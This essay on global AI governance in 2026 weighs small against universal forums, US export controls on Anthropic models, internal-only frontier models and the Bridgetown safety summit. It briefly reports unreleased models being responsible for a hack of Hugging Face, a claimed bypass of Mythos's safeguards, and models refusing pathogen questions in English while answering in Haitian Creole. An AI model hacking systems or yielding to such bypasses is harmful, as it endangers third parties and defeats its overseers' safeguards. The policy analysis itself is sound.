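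Hosting clearly gave India more influence, since it set the themes and led work on a text that both Washington and Beijing accepted. Other developing countries gained less, mostly attention and a chance to be consulted. A South Centre paper calls for the UN to hold later sessions of its Dialogue in the Global South and for organisers to pay for poorer countries to attend. The second session will be in New York.

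## Whether wider inclusion helps or hinders work on frontier risks

Poorer countries may deserve more say in AI governance, but including them could make an agreement on dangerous AI harder to reach. A forum of 190 governments could be too slow and too divided to deal with risks that a few companies create. A forum that spends its time on access and development could also neglect severe risks. Saran does not seem to have answered either objection in public, and a news search found no comment from him on slowing frontier AI, so the replies in this section come from other people.

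### The case for a small forum

Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Adan wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research centre. It lists the reasons rich countries have for talking mostly to each other. Small groups of similar countries can agree faster. Most of the risk comes from the few countries that host the leading AI companies, so those countries could deal with most of it among themselves. Rules can also spread later, as with the global minimum tax rate, which began in talks within the OECD and the G20 and came to include more than 130 countries.

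The point about where the risk comes from still holds. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent, according to figures from the UN's new scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Suppose governments wanted every company to let outside experts test its latest model before it trained a larger one. American and Chinese inspectors could enforce that at a fairly small number of data centres, whether or not Malawi had signed the agreement.

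The UN's experience suggests that a universal forum is slow. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging agreement the co-chairs found: AI's promise for development, the divides in compute and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Safety had its own session, but none of the four areas is about testing or limiting the most capable models. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes this to a tension in any universal process, because including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to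 agree on more than the least that every country will accept.

It is less clear that a small group would do better, because small groups agree quickly only when their members want similar things. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) adds that American AI companies were at odds with their own government. Even the smallest useful forum would include both countries, and Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that President Trump had called concerns about AI risk a "hoax".

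The fastest progress came from a group in between. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call to control frontier AI models through testing before release and independent evaluation, and to consider whether the world needs a new institution. Twenty-two leaders supported it at the start. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). However, the call is only an appeal, which is much easier to agree on than inspections.

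### Legitimacy, compliance and regulatory arbitrage

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly in September that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as Jahangir and Hendrix record. Saran's argument depends on the same premise, which is stronger for some rules than for others. If the United States and China agreed to stop training a dangerous model, people in Barbados would be safer even if nobody had consulted them. But somebody also has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and a country that earns billions from frontier AI may accept a risk that Barbados would refuse. Rules about who may buy or build AI burden outsiders more directly, which gives them a stronger claim to help write those rules.

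Adan argues that countries are more likely to comply with rules they helped to write. For some risks, one country's failure to comply is enough to endanger people everywhere. If it lets a developer publish software that helps design biological weapons, for example, people in any country can download it. Her historical evidence is weaker. She cites two agreements led by major economies, one on investment and one on counterfeiting, that seem to have faltered because other countries distrusted them. But the investment talks collapsed after France withdrew in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012, so opposition in rich countries was a major cause of both failures.

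Many governments could not comply even if they wanted to, and joining the negotiations would not give them the staff to investigate a cyberattack. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cites a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, came close to inviting it at the General Assembly, where he promised no pre-emptive regulation, limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and tax incentives. A company that disliked testing rules elsewhere could run its agents from Argentina. Including Argentina in a wider forum might not help, since its government hopes to gain from having looser rules than other countries. President Emmanuel Macron's idea of making market access conditional on safety principles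 might work better, because a company would have to meet the principles wherever it was based. A few large markets could therefore reduce arbitrage without universal membership, provided they agreed with each other.

They would have less control over AI that people can get elsewhere. The Washington think tank CEPA expected Chinese systems, many with fewer guardrails, to match Anthropic's Fable 5 model within months. Adan also warned in 2023 that excluded countries might join a rival group led by China. She was partly right, as 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai. But experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments, and noted that few African countries had joined.

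### When slowing down becomes gatekeeping

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on "pacing" the frontier, or slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, responded at the Security Council. He agreed that people should limit the speed and nature of future AI capabilities, but he worried that a few countries or companies would set the pace and hold everyone else back, so that a safety agenda became "a strategy of technological exclusion", according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). A similar worry exists in the West, where Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American companies.

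Governments could slow frontier AI development without shutting anyone out. Suppose they capped training runs at the size of today's largest. The leading American companies could not go any bigger, but a smaller developer such as India's Sarvam AI could keep growing until it reached the cap, so the gap between them would shrink. If governments instead allowed large runs only by companies that had passed an expensive safety review, the American companies could afford the review but Sarvam might not. Dar's warning is a much stronger objection to the review than to the cap.

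The United States had already responded to a security concern by banning foreign users. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that export controls would apply to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. The department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The Menlo Park group had this kind of cut-off in mind when it asked for model assurance six months earlier.

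Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then suggested to the G7 that "trusted partners" could have privileged access to the latest models, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, thinks the episode undermined the administration's plan to export American AI when other countries already wanted to depend on it less.

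Companies could also close off access themselves. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many staff no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. They are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want training to stop altogether.

Keeping the models internal would restrict access more than the June controls did, because Americans outside the companies would lose access too. Model assurance would not help, because it protects a customer's access to a model already on sale. The companies could still sell products built on an internal model, for science or business use, but they would choose the customers and uses, and regulators in other countries would have nothing to test.

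The danger might not stay inside the company either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and she reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If the most dangerous models never leave American companies, only the American government can inspect them, which favours a small forum. But everyone else would then depend on what that government chose to disclose, which would give them good reason to want a seat.

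Two kinds of evidence would do much to settle the dispute over membership. One is how long it takes for a freely downloadable model to match the frontier on dangerous tasks, such as helping with a biological weapon. If it takes many years, an agreement among the countries that host the leading companies could contain most of the risk until then, but if it takes months, many more governments have to take part. The other is whether countries that help to write a safety framework go on to apply it more often than similar countries that receive it finished. That comparison would have to allow for keen governments being more likely to help with the writing.

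### The move from "safety" to "impact"

The summits' names changed from "safety" at Bletchley Park to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution in Washington, describes the last two as "a clear move away from governance and safety" towards innovation and national AI champions. It mainly criticises the New Delhi organisers for keeping civil society groups out of the important discussions while technology executives took part. It doesn't discuss biological weapons or loss of control, so the charge that the summits pushed severe risks aside goes further than the paper does.

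Companies' promises support that further step. Their commitments in Seoul dealt with intolerable risks, while their promises in New Delhi were about usage data and neglected languages, which have almost nothing to do with catastrophe.

It is harder to blame developing countries for the summits' shift away from safety. Rich countries had made much of that shift by widening the agenda in Seoul and Paris, before India hosted a summit.

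The consultations before the Geneva Dialogue are better evidence that membership affects the agenda. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first. The ranking doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, but it suggests that a forum run by governments will tend to put development ahead of safety. The governments' ranking may not reflect what their citizens want. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group.

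Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, also object to the assumption in Geneva that more access to AI is always good. They think it hides the question of who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads. Saran's fourth premise, that developing countries need AI, rests on much the same assumption.

Governments in the Global South disagree about AI risk. Nigeria's vice president told the UN General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow down. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, stressed each nation's right to develop its own models. Including all of them would bring this disagreement into the negotiations, which could make the resulting text on frontier risk stronger or weaker.

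### Whether safety work helps development

Five months before the New Delhi summit, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argued that safety and development need not compete, because people adopt a technology when they trust it. Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA spread widely because users believed it was secure. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never operated, which the authors attribute to neglect of local risks. They wanted India to use its summit to renew attention to the risks of advanced AI.

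These examples are about ordinary reliability, and M-PESA's success is weak evidence about whether Kenya would gain from tests for loss of control. Their argument about cyberattacks is more relevant, because frontier models can help attackers. A ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4 percent of a year's GDP. That is a large loss compared with the roughly 4 percent that AI could add to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, according to an IMF estimate cited by Dunya News. They also put the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at $4.12 billion, or 10 percent of GDP, but those figures can't both be right, because $4.12 billion is well under 1 percent of the continent's GDP.

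Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, look further ahead, to AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expected it within five to ten years. They think it could make poor countries poorer, wars more destructive and authoritarian governments harder to remove. It could also manipulate people on a new scale and further marginalise their cultures. Developers could fail to control it, with consequences up to human extinction. Weak state institutions, frequent conflict and reliance on cheap labour would make many of these harms worse in the Global South.

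The economic argument is that AI could replace work that countries now export. A call centre in Nairobi might answer questions for a British bank because Kenyan wages are low. Once AI can do the job for less, the bank no longer needs the call centre, and Kenya loses the jobs and the export income.

This supports Saran's call for inclusion, since the countries with the most to lose have little control over what companies build. Abungu and colleagues want people who care about the Global South to influence the development of highly capable AI itself, and "Moving Horizons" offers little for that stage. They also give a good reason to doubt a mainly developmental agenda, because the call centre could still have closed even if New Delhi had granted everything on ORF's list, including the infrastructure fund.

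They undermine the idea that access to AI is enough to achieve development. They don't show that development is the wrong aim, since most of the harms they describe are harms to development. Loss of control fits their argument less well, because extinction would be equally bad for rich and poor countries and so gives the Global South only the same claim to a seat as everyone else.

### The Bridgetown summit

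The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. António Guterres called there for talks on an AI risk management framework. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot afford to apply it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

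A small developing country co-hosted a summit on frontier risk and put safety and development on the same programme. This is good evidence that wider inclusion need not push severe risks aside, but much weaker evidence that inclusion reduces those risks. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and Guterres, who proposed it, leaves office at the end of December.

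Mottley also wanted to make it a condition of sale that a government have a "kill switch" to cut off its country's access to a company's models in an emergency. The switch might protect a Barbadian bank from an AI agent it had bought, but not from a model that its developer had never sold.

A practical reason to include more countries in safety work also emerged in Bridgetown. A brief from the UN's scientific panel, released the day before, found that AI models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If a model refused in English to explain how to spread a pathogen but answered in Haitian Creole, testers in California might miss the failure, and any resulting outbreak would spread beyond Haiti.

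The next AI summit, themed "Bridging Innovation and Trust", will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It will help show whether developing countries are the reason severe risks get less attention. Switzerland is rich, so if companies again make no promises about severe risks there, the hosts' level of development is probably not the explanation. Answering the separate question of whether safety work helps development would require comparing similar countries over several years, some with their own AI testing and incident response teams and some without, to see which adopted AI faster and lost less to attacks and failures.
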